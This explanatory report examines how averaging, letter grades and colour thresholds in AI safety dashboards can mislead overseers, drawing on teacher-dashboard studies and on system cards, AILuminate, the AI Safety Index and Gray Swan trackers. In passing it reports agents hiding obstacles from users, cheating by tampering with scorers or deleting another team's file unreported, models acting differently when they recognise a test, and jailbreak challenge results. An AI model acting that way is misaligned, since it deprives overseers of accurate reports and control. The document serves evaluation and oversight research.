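# How overseers can misread aggregated AI safety scores: evidence from teachers' dashboards

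## What AI safety dashboards show, and why studies of teachers bear on them

An AI safety dashboard summarises how an AI model behaved in many tests, for people who must make decisions about that model. It may be a table in a developer's report, a web page with charts, or little more than a grade. In this report, an "overseer" is anyone who has to judge an AI system's safety from reported results, such as laboratory staff who approve releases, board members, auditors and regulators. Hardly anyone has studied how overseers read these dashboards, but educational researchers have spent more than a decade studying how teachers read dashboards that summarise pupils' work.

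### An example from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) is a public web page where visitors can pick a type of test and compare how the company's models did on it. The page covers four types: requests for content that OpenAI's policies forbid, "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), factual errors, and conflicts between instructions of different priority. For forbidden content, an automatic grader checks whether the model produced anything unsafe and whether it refused a harmless request. OpenAI calls the hub a snapshot and says it shows only a subset of its tests. The company also uses the hub's tests internally, as "one part of our decision making about model safety and deployment".

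Fuller results appear in system cards, the reports that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (6 August 2026) accompanied an update to the models behind ChatGPT. Its main safety table has eight rows, one for each hazard category, and six columns, one for each version of the model. A hazard category is a kind of harm that the tests cover, such as extremism, gore or self-harm. Each cell holds a number between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

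Self-harm also turns up in three further tables of the same card, because OpenAI tested for it in four ways. Someone who wants to know whether the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, handles the subject better or worse than its predecessor finds these figures:

| Test for self-harm | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations modelled on real use | 0.937 | 0.934 |
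| Stricter standards for users under 18 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Requests that combine text and images | 0.938 | 0.923 |
| Long conversations with a simulated user | 0.967 | 0.901 |

One score rose, two fell slightly, and the last fell by more than six points out of 100. OpenAI found only the last change statistically significant. It reported no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm during online experiments, released the model, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the scores and the online results differed. Another overseer with the same table might have held the update back or asked to read the conversations that went wrong, and the four scores alone are not enough to determine which choice was right.

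Even the meaning of a single cell takes some work. In the long conversations, the score is the share of the model's messages that break no safety policy. The violation rate, the share of test responses judged to break a safety standard, is whatever remains:

violation rate = 1 − score

So the fall from 0.967 to 0.901 means that the violation rate tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the result does not imply that one message in ten goes wrong when real people talk to ChatGPT about self-harm. In the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534 per cent of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which means roughly one in 2,100 would. It projected this figure from the pattern of conversations with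 the previous model. A hurried reader could easily compare the two scores directly because both are shares of acceptable responses, but the 0.901 comes from a deliberately hard test, while the 99.9534 per cent is a forecast of everyday use.

### What lies behind a score

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves on tasks or prompts chosen to reveal dangerous abilities or unwanted conduct. An explainer for policymakers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides these tests into two kinds. Model safety evaluations assess only the model's output, such as whether it answers a dangerous question in virology. Contextual safety evaluations assess what people can do with the model. For example, an evaluator might compare how far one group of testers gets on a task with the model's help and how far another gets without it.

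In both groups, evaluators measure a proxy for the harm they are worried about. For biological risk, they measure whether a model could help someone prepare an attack, such as by supplying relevant information or shortening the planning. CSET compares a benchmark, a fixed set of questions put to every model, to an exam taken in class. The comparison includes the weaknesses of exams, since a good mark does not always show that a student understands the subject, and developers can "teach to the test".

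An aggregate score is one number computed from many results, usually by averaging. Every cell in OpenAI's tables is already an aggregate, since it condenses a whole set of responses into one share. A second round of averaging would condense the rows as well. OpenAI keeps its eight main hazard categories apart, but anyone can combine them with equal weights:

aggregate score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈) / 8

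The result is 0.942 for the June model and 0.922 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Equal weighting is a debatable choice because it treats a lapse over gore as seriously as a lapse over sexual content involving minors.

### Kinds of display and who reads them

Result tables in system cards are the most detailed of the current displays, and they have at least two audiences. Before a release, company staff use the results to decide whether the model may go out. For two smaller models covered in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an internal report on safeguards went to the Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation, and the company's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Outsiders received a public summary of that report. After a release, the card's readers are customers, journalists, researchers and officials, who decide whether to use the model,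 criticise it or look into it further. They have a lot to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate pages for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, the capacity of AI to improve itself, safeguards and threat modelling, among others. The GPT-6 Astra card opens with seven numbered points that condense its already summarised results for people who will not read the rest.

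Other organisations condense safety results further. The AILuminate benchmark gives a model a grade in words, which suits a company choosing a model to build on. The AI Safety Index issues report cards on whole companies, mainly for the public and policymakers. The security startup Gray Swan runs a public tracker that compares how often different developers' agents cheat on tasks. Such comparisons are needed because overseers have often had no shared test on which to compare two companies. When Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched a shared set of tests, *HELM Safety* (2024), it complained that each developer reported on a narrow and idiosyncratic selection. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluations of the leading models in March 2024 used only 12 of them.

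Governments and independent testers also produce reports. The British government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, set out its approach to testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It expects developers to use its findings to strengthen their safeguards, and governments to use them to prepare for new risks. It also considers the science too young for certification, and says that an independent test can provide a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses but not confident assurance that the system is safe. A reader who treats a good result as a safety certificate therefore concludes more than the testers would.

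### Dashboards in classrooms

A learning-analytics dashboard summarises data about pupils or students, usually for their teacher. Learning analytics is the wider field, which studies records of learners' activity in software in order to improve how they learn.

*The function of teacher dashboards depends on the amount of time pressure* (van Leeuwen and Rummel, 2022) describes a typical case. Primary-school pupils work on fractions in pairs, using a program called Mathtutor. Each child controls a different part of the exercise, so neither can finish it alone. The pairs may be working on different tasks and at different levels. Some are stuck on the mathematics, and others are failing to cooperate. Several may raise their hands at once, while a pair with a serious misconception may not ask for help. The teacher can sit with only one pair at a time, and teachers commonly lose their overview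 of the class. The program records what every pair does, and a dashboard can gather those records into one display, which the teacher checks to decide which pair to help next.

Dashboards differ in how much of that decision they leave open. A mirroring dashboard only shows the data, an alerting dashboard also flags a pair that departs from a standard, and an advising dashboard adds an explanation of what is wrong.

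The early hope for these tools was that more information would lead to better teaching, but the results were mixed. Van Leeuwen and Rummel recount that some studies found mirroring dashboards made teachers better at detecting meaningful classroom events, while a 2015 experiment found no improvement. The proposed explanation was that teachers drew different conclusions from the same information, and so did not always turn first to the group that most needed them.

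A dashboard changes nothing in a classroom until a teacher interprets it and acts on it, so researchers began to study the teachers as well as the displays. *Teacher and Student Facing Learning Analytics*, a handbook chapter by van Leeuwen, Teasley and Wise, treats interpreting and acting as separate difficulties. Interpreting, or sensemaking, involves noticing something in the data, explaining it and deciding what it calls for. A teacher can do this well and still act badly, for example by correctly seeing that a pair of students is stuck and then giving them help they cannot use.

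Readers of AI safety results disagree in much the same way. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. Most people would probably read that as no change. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews system cards at length, took it as bad news in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He expects such tests to grow more misleading as models improve, and the challenge itself to get harder, so that "similar scores indicate we are losing ground". This is one commentator's view, not a study of readers, but he disagrees with the reassuring interpretation over what an unchanged score means when the model has changed, not over the figures.

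### From result to action

Between a raw test and a decision there are several places where meaning can be lost or added:

results → average → grade or colour → noticing → explanation → action

Testers collect individual responses and mark them, then someone averages the marks and may turn the average into a grade, a colour or a verdict. Whoever builds the display controls these steps. The reader then notices one detail among many, finds a reason for it and decides what to do.

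Scores can be wrong before anyone interprets them. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. Readers could not have detected the error from the table. Turning scores into a verdict also takes judgment that readers cannot see in the verdict. In the same card, OpenAI lists four tests of biological and chemical ability, each with a threshold, the value at which a score changes grade, colour or required action. GPT-6 Sol, one of the smaller models, scored above the threshold on two tests and below it on the other two, in one case by less than a point (79.2 per cent against 80). OpenAI treats the model as having "High" capability in this domain. This is the cautious choice and brings stronger safeguards, but someone who sees only "High" cannot tell whether the case was clear, narrow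 or mixed.

A case from late 2026 covers the whole chain, from testing to public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation received early access to the model on 26 October and tested several variants with different protections switched on. One variant had its biological classifiers, which are separate filters around the model, disabled so that the test would show what the model refused by itself. This variant rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening. SecureBio noticed that earlier models had refused under the same conditions, and it delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then provided an updated variant, which refused every request on the task. The public release followed on 17 November.

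The variants with full production safeguards refused the task both before and after the correction. An overseer who saw results only for the finished product would have seen a perfect score on this task and had no reason to ask questions. The weakness was visible only because SecureBio reported the layers of protection separately and knew what earlier models had done.

Overseers can respond to a score by testing further, as well as by releasing a model or refusing to. At UK AISI, a surprising result from quick automated tests leads to slower, more intensive ones, in which experts probe the model by hand. Teachers do something similar when they check a dashboard and then go over to listen to a pair of students, since they treat the display as a reason to look more closely. UK AISI also hopes to define in advance which results would cross a capability threshold and so call for action. Its staff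 would then work out part of what a result means before they see it, in calmer conditions.

It is unclear how far the classroom findings apply to AI overseers. Teachers and AI overseers both judge something complex from a summary that other people designed, and neither can inspect everything it summarises. Their situations differ, most obviously because a teacher can walk across the room and check. Classroom studies therefore provide direct evidence only about teachers, and applying their results to overseers requires an inference. That inference is stronger when a finding depends on general features of how people read, such as the tendency to notice a bright colour in a crowded table, and weaker when it depends on what a teacher knows about particular children.

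## How averaging hides failures

A safety result can lose information as soon as someone averages it. For a test with several hazard categories, the usual formula is the weighted mean:

aggregate score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each x is the result in one category (for instance, its violation rate), each w is that category's weight, and n is the number of categories. With equal weights, the formula reduces to the ordinary average.

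In a hypothetical example, models A and B each answer 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories, and each fails 120 times in total.

| | Failures in each of categories 1–11 | Failures in category 12 | Aggregate violation rate | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 98 | 1.0% | 9.8% |
| Model B | 10 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

An overseer who sees only that both models have an overall failure rate of 1.0 per cent will think they are equally safe. That figure doesn't show that A fails a fifth as often as B in eleven categories and nearly ten times as often in the twelfth. Some overseers would still prefer A if the twelfth category is gore, but probably none would if it is help with building weapons.

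Whether the two models are equally safe depends on who sends the prompts. If ordinary users stray into the twelve categories equally often, both models will give about one bad response in a hundred, and the average is a fair summary. Someone who wants the harmful material in category 12 will send all their requests there and get a bad response 9.8 per cent of the time from A and 1.0 per cent of the time from B, so the average describes deliberate misuse less well than it describes accidents.

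*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023) describes a system, older than the current generation of models, that classified faces as male or female with 90 per cent accuracy. A later breakdown by group showed that it misclassified women with darker skin 34.7 per cent of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8 per cent of the time. Such a breakdown requires the individual results, and Burnell cites an analysis in which only 4 per cent of papers at leading AI venues reported theirs in full. Similarly, a teacher who had only the class average in the fractions lesson described earlier could not tell which pair was stuck.

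### Weights and the mix of test items

Suppose an overseer decides that category 12 matters as much as the other eleven together. Model A's aggregate rises to 5.0 per cent and B's stays at 1.0. If another overseer considers category 12 irrelevant to the product and gives it no weight, A scores 0.2 per cent and looks five times safer than B, although neither model's responses have changed. Statistics cannot show which overseer is right, because the weights express how bad one kind of harm is compared with another.

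The mix of test items has the same effect and is easier to miss. If the testers had only 100 prompts for category 12, perhaps because specialists had to write them, and pooled all the prompts, Model A would fail about 32 times in 11,100, or 0.3 per cent, while B would remain at 1.0 per cent. Category 12 would then count for a tenth as much as any other category, even though nobody chose that weight.

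### Merging unlike measures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) averages on a larger scale. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

Grading starts with the evidence, which the institute's staff collected from public documents and a company survey. A panel of seven outside experts then read it. Each expert gave every company a letter grade in the domains assigned to that expert, and was free to decide how much each indicator mattered. Letters correspond to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averaged the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, and then averaged the domains:

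overall score = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₆) / 6

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66, a C+. Its domain grades ranged from B+ for information sharing to D+ for existential safety, which covers a company's preparation for extreme risks from future systems. No company scored above D+ in that domain. In the overall score, a good record of publishing documents offsets a weak plan for keeping control of an AI system, and a reader may well doubt that it should.

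Weighting domains equally also gives indicators unequal weights, because information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. If an expert treats the indicators within a domain alike, each information sharing indicator counts for 1/60 of the overall score and each existential safety indicator counts for 1/24. Readers cannot check how each expert graded, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. A domain score of C could come from two experts who both gave a C, or from one who gave a B and another who gave a D. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use discretion and keeping grading consistent.

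Changes in the item mix also make grades hard to compare over time. OpenAI fell from C+ in the Winter 2025 edition to C in Summer 2026. Between the editions, the institute added two indicators to the current-harms domain, on serious incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. OpenAI's score is also close to a grade boundary, so a small change could have lowered its grade. Readers can't tell from the letter grades alone whether OpenAI's conduct got worse or the new indicators counted against it.

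Different behaviours can be lumped together even before scores are averaged, when a tester marks a single response "pass" or "fail". Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that the same recorded failure may come from a lack of ability, a safety refusal, conflicting instructions, a broken tool or a false report of progress. If testers record only whether the model refused or answered, they cannot tell a safe model from an over-cautious or incapable one. Reynolds accepts a pass/fail label where the thing measured is stable and suited to such a label, and where someone can justify the decision rule.

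The paper's small pilot also shows how an average can hide a grader's failures. An AI judge graded 54 model outputs, and its labels matched the author's in 66.7 to 98.1 per cent of cases, depending on the type of label. Most outputs were unproblematic, so a judge could score well by giving the common label every time. On the outputs that the author had marked as risky, exact agreement was zero. The pilot used only 18 test items and one person's labels as the standard, so it provides little evidence about AI judges in general, but it shows why high overall accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy on rare cases, which are usually the important ones in safety testing.

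### Repeated attempts

A violation rate normally describes one attempt. If each attempt has the same chance p of causing a failure, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on 1 per cent of attempts, 100 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. In spring 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and Gray Swan ran a month-long public challenge in which participants tried to get AI agents, which can use tools as well as talk, to break rules in 44 ways. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and 62,000 successes, or about 3.4 per cent. The success rate ranged from 1.47 to 6.49 per cent across models, but participants made every model fail many times on all 44 behaviours, and the model with the lowest rate still failed 1,613 times.

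The table applies the formula to these two rates, the invented example, and the lowest rate in a similar challenge that Gray Swan ran in November 2026.

| Failure rate per attempt | At least one failure in 10 attempts | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (lowest, November 2026) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1.0% (invented example) | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1.47% (lowest, 2025) | 14% | 77% | over 99.9% |
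| 6.49% (highest, 2025) | 49% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The 2025 rates are per conversation and the 2026 rate is per message, so the rows do not measure progress between the two challenges. They do show that large differences between models after ten attempts can almost disappear after a thousand.

Real attempts are not independent, though, and the November challenge gives some idea of how far they depart from the formula. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8 per cent of the messages succeeded. If every message had the same independent chance, anyone who sent 200 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Many of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but skill must also have varied a good deal. The 2.8 per cent is therefore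 an average over very different attackers, and a determined expert may succeed much more often.

### What counts as a failure

Someone has to decide which answers count as failures, usually by writing instructions for an AI judge. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much results depend on that decision. They took five benchmarks whose harm categories all derive from the usage policies of major AI providers, and separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer, meaning the judge together with its instructions and scale. They then ran all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer on 13 open-source models. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers graded that same answer, so any disagreement came from the scoring.

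The scorer from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark treats almost any answer as unsafe, and it rated 97 per cent of answers unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which checks for specific harmful details, rated about 12 per cent of answers to the same prompts unsafe. Across the study, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points against 9.9). This held for only eight of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive.

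Although a harsh scorer lowers every model's score, the ranking of models held steady only at the extremes. The safest model, a version of Google's Gemma 2, always ranked among the safest three, and two models whose refusals someone had deliberately removed stayed near the bottom. Models in the middle changed places, and one that its makers had adapted for finance ranged over nine places out of 13. Overseers rarely need a benchmark to reject the worst model, but they face hard choices between middling ones, whose rankings were the least stable.

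Agreement also depended on the type of harm. If "privacy" means the same thing in every benchmark, different benchmarks' privacy rankings of models should be more alike than one benchmark's rankings for privacy and for another harm, such as malware. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested this with rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
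|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the top four categories pass the test, all narrowly, and the bottom three fail badly. The researchers suggest that benchmarks converge on what counts as unsafe when harms are concrete, because those harms are easier to define. Scorers disagreed most over borderline responses, such as an answer that explains how a data breach exposes people but gives no usable steps, or a refusal with a long explanation. The analysis is exploratory and matches categories by name, so some of the disagreement may come from prompts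 that differ in subject.

An equal-weight average over these ten categories gives the privacy result the same weight as the fraud result, even though the privacy result is less reliable. A different benchmark could have ranked the models quite differently on privacy.

### Whether one safety score can replace another

The same problem is more acute for agents, because "agent safety" covers several distinct kinds of conduct. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer choosing between models could substitute one agent-safety benchmark for another. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and judges whether each was safe. In InjecAgent and AgentDojo, an agent encounters instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it works with. In AgentHarm, someone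 asks the agent to carry out a harmful task in several steps. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison covers the 18 models that completed the other three benchmarks.

The three benchmarks ranked those models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm with a safety score of 0.89. It came last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, getting 4 per cent right, and second to last at resisting planted instructions. This may be partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A weak model can therefore score well by failing at harmful tasks rather than refusing them, and the score does not show which happened.

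The benchmarks measure different behaviour, so the authors do not regard the disagreement between them as a fault. They object to treating any one score as the measure of an agent's safety. They did not test dashboards that show or combine several scores, so the audit does not show how well carefully combined scores would work.

One of the headline metrics had a further weakness. R-Judge reports an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that answers "unsafe" every time catches everything, and its F1 depends only on π, the proportion of records that really are unsafe:

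F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, the share of unsafe records (π) is 0.527, so a monitor that flags every record would get an F1 score of 0.690. An overseer who ranked by F1 would have placed that monitor above five of the 21 models with valid results, though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

Wang and colleagues tested whether safety scores follow a model's capability, which they measured with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. The results differed between safety measures. More knowledgeable models were better at sorting R-Judge's records overall (a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU), but hardly better at recognising the harmless ones (0.16). They succeeded more often at ordinary customer-service tasks (0.60). They behaved worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44 across 21 models). That correlation shrank to −0.16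 when the researchers extended the sample to 40 models, but there is too little data to tell whether the relation really weakened. After adjusting for knowledge, the researchers found the clearest link between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test (0.72), which is expected because both measure compliance with harmful requests.

Small samples can also mislead. With seven models, the researchers saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

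### Two cases from late 2026

The GPT-6.2 models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most, but not all, of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, that the newer models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

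OpenAI did not average these tests. If it had, the gain and the loss would have partly cancelled, and the result would have looked like no change. The loss matters because users rely on an agent's own report to know whether it finished the job. An agent that takes fewer improper actions but leaves out more of what went wrong may be harder to supervise. A careful reader can find the problem in the system card, where it has its own page under the heading "Blocker Deception". The fix is part of Codex, so it presumably does not protect a company that builds its own product on the models.

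Gray Swan averages its scores. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test in Gray Swan's tracker, which appeared at the start of December 2026. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

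For each of 20 models, Gray Swan takes the share of runs in which the agent cheated and averages it over the 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0 and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6. Faisal reports 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

Differences of that size are hard to explain away, and an overseer could reasonably act on them. But the rate doesn't show where the cheating happened. A mean of 8.0 per cent over 25 scenarios could come from an agent that cheats in 8 per cent of runs in every scenario, or from one that cheats every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. A company could keep the second agent away from those two kinds of task, but it would have to watch the first all the time.

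*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) claims in its headline that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to bigger trouble when the stakes are higher. That may be true, but it is more plausible for an agent that cheats everywhere than for one that cheats only when faced with two particular temptations.

The tracker's summaries also show percentages that measure different things side by side. Gemini 4 Neon's entry lists 5.7 per cent for chemical misuse, 6.2 for biological misuse and 8.0 for cheating. The misuse figures are the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards in one attempt, while the cheating figure is for an agent that nobody is attacking. A reader could easily average the three and get 6.6 per cent, which is meaningless. Gray Swan reports them separately and links each entry to a fuller report on the model.

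### When an average is the right summary

Averaging is still useful, and it is the standard way to reduce noise in test results. Suppose model B's true failure rate is 1 per cent in every category. On 1,000 fresh prompts in one category, it could easily fail anywhere from 4 to 16 times by chance. Across all 12,000 prompts, it would usually fail between about 98 and 142 times, an aggregate rate of 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. An overseer who looked only at B's worst category would typically find about 15 failures there and might look for a cause that does not exist. Model A's 98 failures in one category are far outside the range of 4 to 16, so looking for a cause there would be worthwhile.

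Averages also let overseers compare models. Gray Swan's cheating test alone produces 500 results, one for each of 20 models in each of 25 scenarios. Few people could compare the models by reading all of them, and those who tried would probably rely on a few striking results. That is also a way of weighting the results, but a worse one than a published average, which follows a rule that others can check. Averages leave an overseer with a dozen reports to read more time for the cases that need attention.

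This defence of averaging is stronger for some decisions than for others. It is strongest when the results share a unit, when fewer failures in one category really can offset more failures in another, and when the weights match how people will use the model. A company estimating how many bad answers its customers will see in a month meets all three conditions if it weights the categories by real traffic. A laboratory that runs the same test with the same scorer on successive versions of a model, to see whether anything has changed, more or less meets them too, provided it checks the individual categories before concluding that nothing has.

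The defence of averaging weakens when one kind of failure is too serious to be offset by fewer failures of other kinds, or when an attacker can pick the weakest category and keep trying. It also fails when all the results share an error. Averaging cancels random noise because some results come out too high and others too low, but a scorer that misses a certain kind of harm misses it in every category. A model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test could improve all its scores at once. The GPT-6.2 system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported more signs that Astra knew it was being evaluated. Adding prompts would make the average steadier but would not correct these shared errors.

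## How colours, grades and thresholds change what readers see

To turn an average into a grade or a colour, the display's designer divides the range of possible scores into bands and gives each band a grade, such as "Good", or a colour, such as green. All scores within a band then look the same, and two scores on either side of a threshold look different even if they are almost equal.

### How AILuminate grades a model

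The AILuminate benchmark comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops AI benchmarks with companies and researchers. It covers 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical or legal advice, and each test item consists of one prompt and one response. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain how MLCommons converts the results into grades. A group of AI judges marks every response, and MLCommons compares the model's violation rate with that of a reference system:

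relative rate = violation rate of the model / violation rate of the reference system

MLCommons sets the reference rate using the two "accessible" models that do best on the test. Accessible models are those with fewer than 15 billion parameters (a measure of size) that their developers have released fairly openly. The reference rate is the worse of the two models' rates, so at least two accessible models are always graded Good or better.

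| Grade | Rule | Violation rate if the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate | Above 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | More than 0.5 times but less than 1.5 times | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times but less than 3 times | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 6% or more |

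The scale has stayed the same since the launch. MLCommons (2025) numbered its French edition 1.1, but in June 2026 MLCommons still listed the safety benchmark as version 1.0, with these five grades. It had also published a draft jailbreak benchmark that uses the same grading logic.

The last column of the table is an invented example in which models C, D and E have violation rates of 1.1, 2.9 and 3.1 per cent. On 12,000 prompts, the size of the official test in each language, C fails 132 times, D 348 times and E 372 times. C and D both get Good, although D fails more than two and a half times as often as C. E fails only 24 more times than D but gets Fair.

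Those 24 failures could easily be chance. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from one random sample of prompts to another. For the difference between two violation rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on its own n prompts, it is:

standard error = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

For D and E this comes to 0.22 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.2 points between them, so another set of prompts might well reverse their order. C and D are 1.8 points apart, or ten standard errors, which chance cannot plausibly explain. Yet C and D receive the same grade, while D and E receive different ones.

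The thresholds are uncertain too, because MLCommons has to measure the reference rate. If it measured 1.9 per cent instead of 2, the upper limit of Good would fall from 3 to 2.85 per cent, and D would get Fair for the same answers.

Ghosh and colleagues think mistakes by the AI judges cause more error than the choice of prompts. MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so they flag many acceptable answers. Because this also inflates the reference rate, much of the error cancels out in the ratio. Even so, Ghosh and colleagues say the margin of error around a result can span several grades and widens as models get worse, which readers can't tell from the word "Fair" alone.

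### Overall grades and hazard grades

MLCommons also grades each hazard category on the same scale. It bases the overall grade on a single violation rate across all responses, not on an average of the category grades. For each category grade, it calculates the violation rate only from responses to prompts in that category and compares it with the reference rate for the same category.

A model can therefore be graded Good overall and Poor in one hazard category. Suppose the reference system has a violation rate of 2 per cent in each of twelve categories, and a model has a rate of 1.5 per cent in eleven of them and 10 per cent in the twelfth. If every category has the same number of prompts, the model's overall violation rate is 2.2 per cent, which is graded Good. Its rate in the twelfth category is five times the reference rate, which is graded Poor.

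The same grade can also stand for very different violation rates. If the reference system fails 10 per cent of the time on specialised advice, a model that fails 14 per cent of the time is graded Good. If the reference system fails 0.2 per cent of the time on sexual exploitation of children, a model that fails 0.6 per cent of the time is graded Poor. These rates are invented too, but the grading rule allows them. The hazard grades show an overseer where a model does worse than the reference system, which may not be where it fails most often.

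Hazard grades are also less certain than the overall grade, since each depends on only 1,000 responses if MLCommons divides the 12,000 prompts evenly. If the reference model gives harmful answers 2 per cent of the time, a model with a true rate of 2.5 per cent should get Good. On 1,000 prompts, it would get Fair by chance about 18 per cent of the time, but on 12,000 it almost never would. Some failures end up in the wrong category because the calculation puts each harmful answer in the same category as its prompt. For example, if a prompt about defamation produces an answer that defames nobody but helps someone commit a crime, the answer counts as a defamation failure.

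### What "Good" means

On its public results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, MLCommons says the grade Good corresponds to "a competitive level of safety" given the present state of the art. The grade is therefore relative to other chatbots, and a dangerous model could still earn Good if all the accessible models were dangerous.

MLCommons warns on the same page that a good result means only that the testers found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. The test also assumes a naive or moderately knowledgeable user. Ghosh and colleagues expect an expert who adapted the attack to a particular model to get substantially more unsafe answers. In an exploratory study they describe, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its jailbreak prompts from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds of improvement.

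A relative grade can change while the model stays the same. In the example, a model with a violation rate of 2.5 per cent gets Good. If better small models bring the reference rate down to 1.5 per cent, the same model gets Fair. MLCommons intends this, because it wants expectations to rise as the technology improves. But an overseer who sees a model fall from Good to Fair cannot tell from the grades whether the model got worse or its competitors got better. The fixed threshold for Excellent avoids this problem, but if the reference rate fell to 0.06 per cent, a model with a rate of 0.1 per cent would meet the definitions of both Excellent and Fair.

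Ghosh and colleagues give a single grade to help nontechnical users with yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. Hazard grades are for experts, who may care about some hazards more than others. Their case for a single grade is reasonable because most purchasing managers would not know whether a violation rate of 3.1 per cent is high, and a comparison with other systems gives them somewhere to start. A published scale also stops a vendor from choosing a flattering threshold after seeing its results.

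MLCommons sets the thresholds between the five grades, but the buyer still has to decide which grade is good enough, because that depends on how the system will be used. A company might accept a grade of Good for a tool that only its engineers use and reject it for a homework helper.

### Changes that cross a colour boundary

The best evidence on how colour bands affect decisions comes from research on risk matrices. A risk matrix is a grid that plots an event's likelihood against its severity, and designers usually colour the cells from green to red. In *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre, Sutherland and Protopopescu summarise experiments on whether the colours change people's decisions.

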